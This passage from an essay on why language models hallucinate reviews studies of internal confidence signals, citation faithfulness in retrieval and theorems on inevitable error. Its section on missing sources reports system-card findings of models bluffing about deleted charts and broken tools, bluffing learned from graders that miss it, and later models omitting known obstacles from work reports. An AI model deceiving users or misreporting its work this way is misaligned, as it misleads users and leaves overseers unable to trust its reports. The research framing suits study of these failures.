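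Probes have generalized poorly, however. In the experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, a probe on the final hidden state had an average AUROC of 0.687, and it did worse when its training and test questions came from different datasets. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) reports that leading detectors did well on RAGTruth, a standard collection of answers based on supplied documents, mostly because of a spurious correlation in the data. On other data, all of them performed close to chance. A probe that had found a general representation of truth should not do this much worse on new data.

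Even a probe that works may not be detecting self-knowledge. *Grounding Probes* (2026) describes detectors that find unsupported statements by reading the hidden states of an "observer", a different model that processes the text after it has been written. The detectors need no access to the model that wrote the text, so their success may reflect what the observer can work out rather than what the writing model knows. The result may not apply to facts such as a birthday, where the observer has no supplied document to check the answer against. The study also didn't run the same probe on the writing model's own hidden states, so it can't show how much extra information those contain.

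### Familiar names and a default refusal

Researchers get better evidence when they change something inside a model and watch the output. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues did this with Google's small Gemma 2 models in *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024). They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a hidden state into a few active "features" out of many thousands.

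One feature responded to known names of all four types, including LeBron James and "Yellow Submarine". Another responded to names the model had no facts about, including "Wilson Brown", "Turquoise Submarine" and the film "20 Angry Men". When the researchers turned up the unknown-name feature, the smaller model declined to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, and also declined to answer about a famous player. When they removed the model's ability to represent that feature, refusals fell sharply. Turning up the known-name feature made the model invent details about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player.

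The autoencoders were trained on the pretrained model, yet their features controlled refusals in the chat version. This suggests that the model had already learned a signal of familiarity from predicting text, and that post-training connected refusal to it. If so, next-word prediction does give a model some trace of what it doesn't know, contrary to what Ackermann and Emanuilov claim about transformers.

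Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from their employer, Anthropic. Given the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", the model continued with pickleball. Asked the same thing as a chat question, it apologised and said it could find no record of such a person. The refusal worked roughly as follows:

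1. The chat format itself activates "can't answer" features, so refusal is the default.
2. An unfamiliar name strengthens them.
3. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features and let the model reply "Basketball".

When the researchers activated the "known answer" features for Michael Batkin, the model named a sport, such as chess, apparently at random. When they suppressed those features for Michael Jordan, it sometimes replied with something like "Hypothetical" instead of naming a sport.

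The mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact is missing. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he didn't write. Several "known answer" features were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. When asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study, the model declined without any intervention.

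This may help explain invented references, which the singleton theorem doesn't account for well. A prominent researcher's name appears often in the training text, so it can switch off the default refusal even when the model has no reliable link between that person and a particular title. The model then produces a title that fits the field. One example can't show how many false references arise this way, but if the account is right, they should be more common for half-familiar authors than for unknown ones.

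Both groups needed strong interventions. Ferrando and colleagues added changes about twice the size of the hidden state itself. Lindsey and colleagues also report that activating the unknown-name features didn't make the model decline the question about Michael Jordan, and that their method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The two groups have probably found part of the mechanism.

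The part they found responds to a name before there is any answer to assess, so it does not meet Fisher's requirement of assessing whether the answer is true. It is still more than indifference, just as a person who keeps quiet about unfamiliar subjects shows some regard for truth even without checking each remark.

### Recall is not the same as truth

If familiarity is most of what a model registers, its errors about familiar things should be hard to detect. Cheang, Chan and colleagues tested this in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025). A model that has often read "Barack Obama" near "Chicago" may use that association to complete "Barack Obama studied in the city of" correctly and "Barack Obama was born in the city of" incorrectly.

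Researchers gave two small models, Llama 3 and Mistral, 12,293 unfinished factual sentences. For each wrong completion, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the rest of the sentence and measured how much the model's probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they called the error an *associated hallucination*, because it depended heavily on what the model had learned about the subject. Otherwise, they called it *unassociated*. Llama made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

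They then trained detectors to tell each type of error from correct answers. These are the AUROCs for Llama.

| What the detector used | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Attention to the subject's name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |

Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, not whether the recalled information is true. Associated errors made up 14% of all answers about the most popular subjects, where people may be least suspicious, but only 1% about the least popular. Training a model to refuse had the same problem, since Llama learned to refuse 82% of unassociated errors but only 33% of associated ones.

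Some of the overlap comes from the definition, which selects errors that depend on the subject as strongly as correct answers do. The researchers acknowledge this for the attention measurements and point to the hidden states as separate evidence. An AUROC of 0.69 is also above the 0.5 expected by chance. The models were small and had to complete a sentence without reasoning about it first.

This seriously limits what abstention can achieve, but it supports the indifference view less than it may seem to. People who sincerely believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia also recall something false without any inner warning. A model that confuses where Obama studied with where he was born looks more like someone making an honest mistake than like someone who doesn't care. The unassociated errors are closer to what Frankfurt described, and the model does have a warning signal for those.

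### Errors that another wording can fix

Kim and colleagues use *confabulation* only for errors that persist however the question is reworded. If at least one rewording produces the right answer, they call the error a *semantic illusion*, a name taken from a psychology experiment that asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Many people answer "two", even though they know it was Noah.

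Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" in almost the opposite sense, for wrong answers that vary arbitrarily from one attempt to the next. In one of their examples, a model sometimes gives the right target for the cancer drug sotorasib and sometimes the wrong one. Under Kim and colleagues' October 2026 definitions, that would be a semantic illusion.

Kim and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B trivia questions, varying the wording, instructions and sampling settings without adding any hints. When every instruction asked for an answer, 62% of the wrong answers were semantic illusions, 36% were confabulations and 2% were expressions of uncertainty. When they added an instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain, confabulations fell to 4% and expressions of uncertainty rose to 32%.

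The fall suggests that the models had some signal of ignorance that the other prompts had not brought out. But the scoring exaggerates the improvement. An error counts as expressed uncertainty if the model never gets the answer right and admits uncertainty under any condition, so one "I don't know" is enough. A user who asks once might still get the falsehood. The share of semantic illusions barely changed, but it couldn't have fallen, because a question keeps that label once any version has produced the right answer.

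The test can also misclassify lucky guesses as knowledge. Suppose a model has narrowed a question down to eight equally likely answers and picks one at random each time. Over ten independent attempts, it has about a 74% chance of picking the right one at least once, and the error would then count as a semantic illusion. The actual results are compatible with such guessing, since in the typical case only about one rewording in six or eight produced the right answer. Kim and colleagues treat the labels as diagnostic, not as facts about what a model has stored.

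The division is still useful because different signals detect different errors. Among uncertainty-based methods, those that analyzed a model's wording were best at finding expressed uncertainty and worst at finding confabulations. Those that used internal states were best at finding confabulations, so internal states can reveal errors that a model's wording does not. Confabulations that persisted when the model was invited to say "I don't know" were especially hard to detect, and the uncertainty-based methods missed half of them.

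### From a signal to a decision

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct study of whether models *use* their confidence. The researchers gave four models SimpleQA questions in multiple-choice form, with four options and no way to abstain, and measured confidence from the probability of the chosen option. They then asked the same questions with "5" as an option for abstaining.

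GPT-4o's earlier confidence predicted its later abstentions much better than the question's difficulty, its topic or the availability of relevant documents did. But its decisions about when to abstain were crude. GPT-4o was right on 63.7% of the questions when it had to answer them all. When it could abstain, it did so on 56.6% of them but was right on only 69.1% of the rest.

GPT-4o's confidence contained much more information than its decisions to abstain, which followed that confidence only loosely. On a separate set of questions, its confidence had an AUROC of 0.90. If confidence ranked the answers equally well here, abstaining on exactly the 56.6% of questions where it was least confident would have left GPT-4o right on at least 81% of the rest. The prompt may have contributed to the mismatch by falsely warning that some questions might have no correct option.

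To test cause and effect, the researchers changed the hidden states of Gemma 3 27B. They took the difference between its average hidden states on questions where it was confident and questions where it wasn't, and used this as a "confidence" direction. Without this change, the model abstained on 28.2% of the questions. Pushing the hidden states towards low confidence raised the rate to 66.5%, and pushing them towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%.

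That is strong evidence that something inside the model controls abstention, but it is less clear that it is confidence. The researchers defined confidence as the gap between the model's probability for its best answer and its probability for abstaining. The direction they found may therefore be partly a direction for abstaining, which would explain why it changes how often the model abstains.

Gemma's signal was also poor. Its probabilities predicted whether an answer was right with an AUROC of only 0.62, and a probe on its hidden states scored 0.59. Gemma seems to have acted on a confidence signal that had little to do with whether its answers were correct. Another model in the study had a good signal but used it badly.

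Kumaran and colleagues also showed each model its own answer and asked it to rate its confidence on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These ratings separated right from wrong answers less well than the probabilities did. But in all four models they helped to predict abstention even after the researchers controlled for the probabilities. In Gemma, a probe on the hidden state just before the answer explained 39% of the variation in the ratings. These results suggest that when a model says "I'm not sure", its statement reflects an internal state that is related to its decisions, though only weakly to whether its answers are correct.

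### What reaches the reader

Few people ask a chatbot to rate its confidence on a ten-step scale, so most see only the hedges it offers unprompted, such as "I think" or "might". *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin et al., November 2026) reports how well these hedges work. The researchers asked five open-weight models 142 factual questions, each in full and with key information removed. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

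Most wrong answers (75.3%) carried no hedge, although the models hedged more often when they were wrong (24.7%) than when they were right (11.1%). A hedged answer was wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for an unhedged one, so a hedge was some evidence of an error. But hedges were so rare that their absence meant little, and hedging distinguished wrong answers from right ones only slightly better than chance (AUROC 0.56).

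The shortened questions give a clearer test, since anyone who answers one has to guess whom or what it is about. The models asked for clarification or declined on 33.7% of them, which shows that their output can respond to missing information. When they did answer, they were wrong 52.0% of the time, compared with 39.1% on the full questions. Yet they hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to the shortened questions and 22.3% of their wrong answers to the full ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 5.7% of the answers to shortened questions mentioned the missing information or stated an assumption about it.

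The set-up probably discouraged hedging, because the researchers told the models to answer "accurately and concisely" and used the lowest reasoning settings available. The two people scoring the hedges agreed only moderately at first, but completely after rereading the definitions and scoring again. The result describes brief, unprompted answers from these five models well, and their share of unhedged errors ranged from 60.8% to 82.5%. The study didn't measure whether the models had an internal signal, so it doesn't show that they lacked one.

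A model's account of its own working can be unreliable too. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that when Claude adds 36 and 59, one internal path estimates the sum while another works out the last digit. When Claude is asked how it got 95, its answer describes the standard method of carrying the one.

When Claude had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that researchers could find no trace of. Anthropic calls this bullshitting in Frankfurt's sense. The researchers' tools capture only a fraction of what happens in the model, so they could have missed a calculation. But when Claude needed the square root of 0.64, they used the same tools and found the intermediate step it reported. If the difference is real, only some of a model's answers are bullshit, and researchers can sometimes tell which by examining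 the model's internal computation.

### An experiment that could decide the matter

All of these studies use existing models, so researchers have to use a model's correct answers to infer what it has learned. They could avoid this by inventing several thousand people and adding text about most of them to a model's training data. The text would state a birthplace for some of these people. It would mention others just as often, always in connection with some city, but would never say where they were born. The rest wouldn't appear in the text. The researchers would then ask the model where each person was born.

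A model that registers only familiarity would decline to answer about the absent people but give a birthplace for everyone else, naming the associated city when it had read no birthplace. The experiment would then have deliberately reproduced the Karpathy error. A model that registers whether it has the particular fact would answer only when the text had stated a birthplace. The researchers could look for an internal signal that separates people with a stated birthplace from those with only an associated city, then test it on other kinds of fact, such as employers or schools. As a control, they could run the same analysis on a second model not trained on the added text. Any signal that also appeared in the second model would have to come from the names or the questions, not from the first model's knowledge of what it had learned.

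The last step would be to change the signal and see whether abstention and hedging change with it, using a measure of confidence that excludes the probability of abstaining. If they do, the model has the signal, uses it and expresses it in its answers, and "indifferent to truth" would poorly describe how it answers such questions. If a signal exists but doesn't affect the output, the indifference view would be right about the model's behaviour, though developers could try to train the model to use the signal. If there is no signal beyond familiarity, rewarding abstention would reduce guesses about unfamiliar people but leave most errors about familiar ones. The answerability view could accept any of these results, because even a perfect signal of ignorance wouldn't give readers anyone to hold accountable for the answer.

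## Whether retrieval and citations repair the failure

A chatbot can search the web or a set of documents, read what it finds and cite it, instead of answering from memory. If models hallucinate mainly because they lack information, retrieval should prevent most hallucinations. For instance, the title page of Kalai's dissertation is online, so a model that has just read it doesn't need to guess the title.

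But a model can also cite the title page without having used it. It might generate a title from what it learned in training, look for a page that seems to match, and add the link. If the underlying problem is that the text doesn't depend on a source, supplying documents could make the problem harder to see without fixing it.

### How retrieval works and where it goes wrong

The standard method is *retrieval-augmented generation*, or RAG. A search program finds passages related to the user's question, and the software adds them to the model's input, usually with an instruction to answer from them and cite them. The model still writes its answer token by token. The passages change the token probabilities, but nothing stops the model from writing something they don't support.

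The process can fail at four points:

- *Search.* The program returns the wrong document. For Kalai's dissertation, that might be Microsoft's page, which gives a different title.
- *Reading.* The right document is there, but the model misreads it, perhaps by giving the title of a chapter as the title of the dissertation.
- *Writing.* The model adds something that the document doesn't contain, such as a prize that the dissertation never won.
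- *Citing.* The model attaches a citation to a sentence that came from somewhere else.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, describe systems designed to write an answer first and then search for documents to support it. Other systems generate the citations along with the answer. The cited documents may then have shaped the answer, but this method doesn't guarantee that they did.

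### Existence, support and cause

A citation can meet three standards: the source exists, it supports the claim, and it had a causal effect on the claim. Wallat and colleagues call a citation *faithful* only if it meets the last two standards and the model had the document.

The standards come apart in the dissertation example.

| How the chatbot produced its answer | Does the source exist? | Does it support the answer? | Did it affect the answer? |
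|---|---|---|---|
| Invented a title and an interview to cite for it | No | No | No |
| Recalled the right title and cited a real paper on another subject | Yes | No | No |
| Recalled the right title, then found the dissertation and cited it | Yes | Yes | No |
| Read the dissertation but got the title wrong | Yes | No | Yes |
| Read the title off the dissertation | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A reader can follow a link to check that a source exists, and read the source to check that it supports the claim. But the reader can't tell from the answer alone whether the source had any effect on it, because a model can produce the same text whether it read the source or only recalled the title.

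Wallat and colleagues call it *post-rationalization* when a model answers from memory and then picks a document to cite by some shallow match. Asked for Germany's capital, a model that already has the answer "Berlin" might cite a page that only praises Berlin's nightlife, because the word appears there. It might also cite a page that does name the capital, and then nobody would notice that the answer came from memory.

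Whether the answer came from the cited source makes little difference to a reader who opens the dissertation and sees the title. It matters more to a reader who doesn't check, or who can't easily tell whether a long court judgment or a clinical trial supports the claim. A model that looks for a source to fit an answer it already has may also miss sources that contradict the answer.

### How often the citations fail

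Researchers have mostly measured whether cited sources exist and whether they support the claims they are cited for. Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026) summarises a preprint in which Shin and colleagues had three models write 270 cardiology reviews with web search switched on. They checked all 8,050 references against PubMed, a database of medical papers. The share of faulty references was 11.5% for GPT-5.5, 29.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 29.6% for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

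Pure fabrications made up 0.6% of the faulty references, which is fewer than one in 500 of all references. In 77% of the faulty ones, the PubMed number was valid but led to a completely different article. These figures don't establish the shift Yesil Science describes, from invented papers to "real papers cited for claims they never actually made". A reference can name a suitable paper and give the wrong number for it, so a count of wrong numbers doesn't measure how often the papers supported the claims.

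The shift away from fabrication may also be smaller than it looks. PubMed numbers are arbitrary, so a model that generates one without copying it will usually get it wrong. Even an invented number will often lead to a real article, because PubMed holds tens of millions of numbered records. Some of these "misattributions" could therefore be fabricated numbers that happen to match real articles.

As a remedy, Shin and colleagues also tried having a language model check each reference in a separate step. On 270 references that experts had already judged, it caught 60 of the 62 faulty ones and wrongly flagged about three of the other 208. So a model can detect most of these faults when its task is to look for them. The models that wrote the reviews had web search too, but access to a source evidently didn't ensure that they checked the reference against it.

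AI assistants also have trouble supporting their answers about the news. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, had journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assess how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered news questions in 14 languages. It found that 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue, 31% had serious sourcing problems, such as missing, misleading or incorrect attributions, and 20% had major accuracy problems.

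At least 11% of all the answers had a serious sourcing problem but no major accuracy problem, even if every answer with a major accuracy problem also had a serious sourcing problem. A test for false statements alone would have passed those answers. But "sourcing problem" covers missing citations as well as misleading ones, so the 31% figure for serious sourcing problems isn't a rate of false citations.

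The EBU and BBC found significant sourcing issues in 72% of Gemini's answers and in fewer than 25% for each of the other assistants. This gap would be hard to explain if such errors were simply inherent to language models, so much of Gemini's rate probably came from how Google had built the product at the time. Results also improved somewhat between studies. ASIS International reports that 51% of answers had significant issues in a BBC study from February 2025, compared with 37% in the later EBU and BBC study. The 37% must cover only part of the later study, since the figure for all broadcasters was 45%.

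SourceCheckup, which Kevin Wu and colleagues published in *Nature Communications* in 2025, measures support more directly. The software splits a chatbot's medical answer into separate statements, and a language model judges whether the cited pages support each one. Even when GPT-4o could search the web, about 30% of its statements lacked support, and nearly half of its answers were not fully supported. The software's judgments matched a consensus of doctors 88% of the time, so some were probably wrong, but too few to account for all the unsupported statements.

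The cardiology and news studies don't show how much retrieval helped, because they don't report results for the same questions without retrieval. *Hallucination-Free?*, a 2024 Stanford study by Varun Magesh and colleagues, allows a rough comparison. They put about 200 legal questions to commercial research tools that search legal databases and to GPT-4 without such a database. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it was false or cited a source that didn't support it.

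GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the questions, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on 33% and Lexis+ AI on 17%. The legal tools differed from GPT-4 in more than retrieval, so retrieval may not account for the whole improvement. Still, Lexis+ AI's rate was less than half of GPT-4's, which fits the view that missing information causes many hallucinations. But even Lexis+ AI, a paid product for lawyers, hallucinated on about one question in six.

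### Testing whether the source made a difference

To find out whether a document affected an answer, researchers have to change something and run the model again. Wallat and colleagues set out two conditions for a faithful citation. If researchers alter the relevant fact in the cited document, the model should change its answer or get it from another source. If they add irrelevant material and the answer stays the same, the citation should too.

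For the dissertation, the first test would replace the title on the page with an invented one. A model that relies on the page would give the invented title. If the model still gave the real title and cited the altered page for it, it would be answering from memory, not from the page it cited.

Researchers have so far relied on the second test. Khan and Bhuyan gave Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, five passages per question and told it to end each sentence with one citation (*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, September 2026). They took four words from a sentence in its answer, added them to a passage that the sentence hadn't cited, and asked the question again.

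One question was who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model correctly named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but now cited the plot summary, although the article about Ledger was still among the five passages.

Across three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, the model's citation moved to the altered passage for 145 of 1,123 claims, or 13%. On a fourth set, based on other web pages, the same model's citation moved for only 2.9% of claims.

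The rates in the original experiment by Wallat and colleagues were much higher. They used Command R+, a far larger model that Cohere trained specifically for RAG. When they added a short phrase to a relevant passage that the model hadn't cited, it cited that passage in 57% of cases, compared with 12% when they added the phrase to a randomly chosen document. They counted only the 63% to 70% of answers that repeated the phrase, which raises the rates but doesn't explain the whole difference between 57% and 13%. The models, search methods and choice of phrase also differed.

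Khan and Bhuyan added a check that the original lacked by measuring how often the model cites the passage when nobody has planted anything in it. This matters most when the model has already cited the passage for another sentence. Without planting, all of the answers cited such a passage somewhere, compared with 79% to 90% after planting. For the sentence in question alone, they found that planting raised the citation rate by 11 to 20 percentage points.

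They also tested three search agents that other groups had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct final answers. Two of the agents, Search-R1 and ReSearch, moved their citations about as often as the original model. The third, R-Search, was slightly worse on the web pages, at 5.9% compared with 2.9%. The test would probably have detected a change of about seven points in either direction. There is no sign that rewarding correct answers improved the citations.

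This counts against the hope that citations will become faithful as models get more accurate, but it fits the incentive view's general point that training produces what it rewards. Khan and Bhuyan suggest a training penalty for citations that follow planted words. In their test, the agents had to answer from five fixed passages in an unfamiliar format. Their citations might behave differently in normal use, where the agents run their own searches over several steps.

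Khan and Bhuyan conclude that roughly one citation in seven on the Wikipedia questions is unfaithful, but their experiment shows only that four extra words can change which passage the model cites. In the first run, the model cited the article about Ledger and may well have taken the answer from there. As they acknowledge, the passage altered for the second run contains some of the answer's wording, so a model that cites it might only be following the instruction to answer from the passages. They didn't check by hand how often this explanation applies.

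The true rate could also be higher than 13%, because a model might answer from memory and attach a suitable citation that planted words don't change. Altering the fact itself, as in the dissertation example, would better test whether the model used the document.

### When the source is missing

Researchers can also remove the source completely, so that no answer could depend on it. For the 2025 system card of GPT-5, which reports the model's safety tests, OpenAI deleted the charts from CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts. It also tested models with a broken web browser and with programming tasks they couldn't complete. It counted a response as deceptive if it misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions.

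| Test | o3 | GPT-5 (reasoning version) |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about deleted charts: deceptive responses | 87% | 9% |
| Broken browsing tools: deceptive responses | 61% | 11% |
| Programming tasks with an obstacle: deceptive responses | 47% | 17% |
| Unanswerable questions: share on which the model abstained | 44% | 53% |

The earlier reasoning model o3 nearly always responded as if it could see a chart that wasn't there. The absence of a source therefore made little difference to whether it answered, though this doesn't show that o3 ignored charts when it had them.

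OpenAI attributes some of this behaviour to training. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to bluff when a fallible grader rewards bluffs it fails to catch. For GPT-5, OpenAI set tasks that the model couldn't complete, with disabled tools or missing content, and rewarded it for admitting this. The large drop in deceptive responses is some of the best evidence for the incentive view, because it followed a change in what training rewarded. It also counts against the idea that a language model must invent an answer whenever it lacks information.

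But GPT-5 also differed from o3 in other ways, and OpenAI didn't report results for a version without the new training. The tests resembled the training, which included questions about missing images. The improvement was much smaller on AbstentionBench, a broader set of questions that have no good answer. GPT-5 still failed to abstain on almost half of them. The model may have learned to recognise particular kinds of missing source better than missing information in general.

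OpenAI also ran an automated monitor over the models' reasoning in conversations typical of real use. The monitor flagged deception in about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's. GPT-5 did worse than o3 in one category, omitting citations that its instructions required. In many of those cases there was no relevant source, so omitting the citation broke the instruction but was better for the reader than citing an unrelated page.

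Later models have not improved in every respect. OpenAI introduced GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section called "Blocker Deception". According to the card's summary, as relayed by Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), both models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to omit "known obstacles" when reporting their work.

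The word "known" matters because a model that has found that a file is missing, for example, already has the information it needs to write an honest report. Retrieving more documents wouldn't help. The comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, so it doesn't mean that the new models are worse than GPT-5 or o3.

### Training a model to rely on documents

An ordinary model can draw an answer from its training or from the documents it is given. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues, 2026) tried to remove the first source by replacing the names of people, places, organisations and other entities in the training text with placeholders such as "PERSON184". A placeholder stays the same throughout a document but means nothing outside it. The model can therefore learn grammar and how to follow an account of someone's life, but it has little chance to learn facts about particular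 people.

When a user asks a question, the software replaces the names in the question and the documents with placeholders, runs the model, and puts the names back into the answer. If someone asked for Kalai's birthday, the model would receive a question about a placeholder and would have to find the date in the documents or answer without it.

Cohen and colleagues trained pairs of small models that differed only in whether the training text contained names. These results are for a pair with 1.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), trained on 10 billion tokens.

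| Test | Ordinary model | Model trained without names |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia passages), no passage supplied | 24.7% right | 1.1% right |
| SQuAD, passage supplied | 47.7% right | 53.8% right |
| Natural Questions (real search queries), with retrieved passages: score | 35.7 | 44.9 |
| Natural Questions, with retrieved passages: abstentions | 11% | 19% |
| Natural Questions, with a search tool: unsupported answers | 21.5% | 13.2% |

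The ordinary model provides the clean comparison that the legal study lacked. Providing the passage nearly doubled the model's accuracy on SQuAD, but it still got more than half the questions wrong, even though the passage contained the answers. Models this small are poor at reading comprehension by current standards, so this error rate is weak evidence about commercial chatbots.

Training without names made the model better at using documents and more willing to abstain. It also used the search tool more often, on 56% of Natural Questions items compared with 41%. The paper reports relative gains of 20% to 25% with retrieved passages across all its datasets. That fits Natural Questions and a trivia set, but on FEVER, a fact-checking test, the score rose only about 6%, from 79.6 to 84.2.

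Cohen and colleagues explain the gains by saying that a model with little to recall has to rely on evidence. Some of their own results make this less certain. When they continued training an ordinary model on text without names, its average score with supplied passages rose from 43.1 to 46.8, about three quarters of the gain from removing names throughout training. Yet its score without passages fell only from 34.1 to 28.5, so it had kept most of its knowledge.

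Removing half the names from the start had nearly the opposite effect. The score without passages dropped to 20.9, while the score with them reached only 44.5. Practice in reading about unfamiliar names may therefore matter more than forgetting familiar ones. But the model with continued training also had more training in total, which could explain some of its gain. If the gain comes from practice, developers might get much of it without giving up so much recall.

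Because the full method trains a model without names, the model can answer almost nothing about particular people or places when search fails. The researchers trained each model on examples from the tests before scoring it. They also used at most 20 billion tokens of text, whereas developers of leading models use trillions, and nobody yet knows whether the gains would hold at that scale.

A model that relies on a document also depends on that document's accuracy. If the search returned Microsoft's page, a model with no memory of Kalai's work would have no basis for rejecting the title on that page, while one that had learned the right title could at least detect the conflict.

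## Whether better models and training can end fabrication

Search tools reduce false answers without eliminating them, so accuracy still depends heavily on the model and its training. Several computer scientists have proved theorems that they believe rule out a model that never hallucinates. Meanwhile, developers keep releasing models with more factual knowledge, and researchers have begun training models to abstain from answering.

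### A question that every model gets wrong

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) starts from a simplified world in which every question has exactly one correct answer. In that world, a model hallucinates if it gets at least one question wrong. The proof uses the diagonal argument, which Georg Cantor devised in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others.

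A table can record every listed model's answer to every listed question. The answers below are invented for illustration.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **Yes** | No | No |
| Model 2 | Yes | **Yes** | No |
| Model 3 | No | Yes | **No** |
| Correct answer | No | No | Yes |

Each correct answer is the opposite of the bold answer above it, so model 1 is wrong about question 1, model 2 about question 2, and so on. This holds even if the list of models is infinite and includes every existing language model at every stage of its training.

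In a variant of the argument, every model is wrong infinitely often. If the questions allow many possible answers, the correct answer to question n can be one that none of the first n models gives. Model 10 is then wrong about every question from the tenth onwards, and model 1 is wrong about every question.

In their proof, Xu and colleagues choose the correct answers after looking at the models' answers. They show that for any list of models, there is some possible set of correct answers on which they all fail. They infer that real models must hallucinate too, because their formal world is part of the real one, but they don't show that the questions people ask have correct answers contrived in this way.

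The halting problem provides a firmer argument, because its correct answers don't depend on any model. The problem is to tell whether a given computer program will eventually stop or run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can always do this. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* adds that a model forced to answer yes or no must be wrong infinitely often. If it were wrong about only a thousand programs, someone could store the correct answers for those in a table and use the model for the rest, which would solve the halting problem after all.

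These theorems have little to do with dissertation titles. Any finite list of facts fits in a table, so the theory of computation doesn't prevent a program from getting every title right.

The definition of hallucination in these proofs is also unusually broad. One task that Xu and colleagues call hallucination-prone is listing every string of a given length made from two letters. For strings of 40 letters, the list has more than a trillion entries. A model that stopped early would fail the task, but most people wouldn't say it had made anything up.

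### Abstaining, and errors that rarely come up

Both arguments assume that the model has to answer. Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that their main theorem doesn't cover models given outside knowledge, such as a database. They add that a model that answers even one question beyond its training data will be wrong in at least one possible world. By that standard, a pocket calculator also hallucinates, because one can stipulate a world in which 3 + 8 is 12.

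Abstaining to avoid every error, though, can mean leaving answerable questions unanswered, as Imamura (2026) shows for formal logic in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*. In a typical system of axioms for arithmetic, some statements have a proof, some have a disproof and some have neither. No program that always finishes can answer "yes" to every provable statement and "no" to every disprovable one, so a program that always finishes and is never wrong must abstain on some statements that have a proof or a disproof. This limit doesn't apply to simpler systems, such as arithmetic with addition but no multiplication. Imamura stresses that the theorem concerns the worst case and doesn't estimate how often real systems hallucinate.

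A model can be wrong about infinitely many questions and still rarely make an error in use. For example, people might ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on through a numbered list of all possible questions. A model that is wrong about every question after the twentieth would then be wrong about infinitely many questions, but its users would meet an error only about once in a million questions.

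Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, use this kind of reasoning to prove that enough correct training data can make the probability of hallucination arbitrarily small. The program in their proof memorises questions and answers, so its training data must include nearly every question that people are likely to ask. The data it needs grows exponentially with the length of the questions, and there are about 2 × 10²⁸ possible strings of just twenty letters. They also show that, without assumptions about how language works, no other method needs much less data in the worst case. Their result is a good reply to the claim that infinitely many errors must be a practical problem, but it gives no reason to expect low error rates from the way developers actually train models.

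### Valid output and breadth

Another group of theorems concerns learning from examples. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) describes a game in which an opponent secretly chooses a "language" (an infinite set of valid strings) from a list of candidates. The opponent reveals valid strings one at a time, and after each one the program must produce a valid string it hasn't seen. Nobody tells the program whether its strings are valid. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that one strategy eventually produces only valid strings, whichever language the opponent chose. This is surprising because Mark Gold showed in 1967 that a program can't in general work out from such examples which language the opponent chose.

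The strategy succeeds by being cautious. Suppose the strings are numbers and the program has seen 4, 8 and 20. The language might be all the even numbers or only the multiples of 4. Producing 6 would be risky, but 12 is valid either way. Further examples would eventually be enough to identify the language if the list of candidates were finite, but with an infinite list they may never be, and the program may draw on an ever narrower part of the language.

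*On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) proves that this loss of breadth is unavoidable for most infinite lists. For these lists, a program that writes token by token can't both stop producing invalid strings and become able to produce every valid string it hasn't seen. But the conflict disappears if the program also sees examples of *invalid* strings. The paper suggests that post-training feedback can supply these examples, since it shows a model which answers are bad.

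This fits the incentive view well. In the theorem, hallucination comes from learning only from valid text while trying to cover everything. Developers can change both conditions, and a chatbot can be useful without being able to state every truth.

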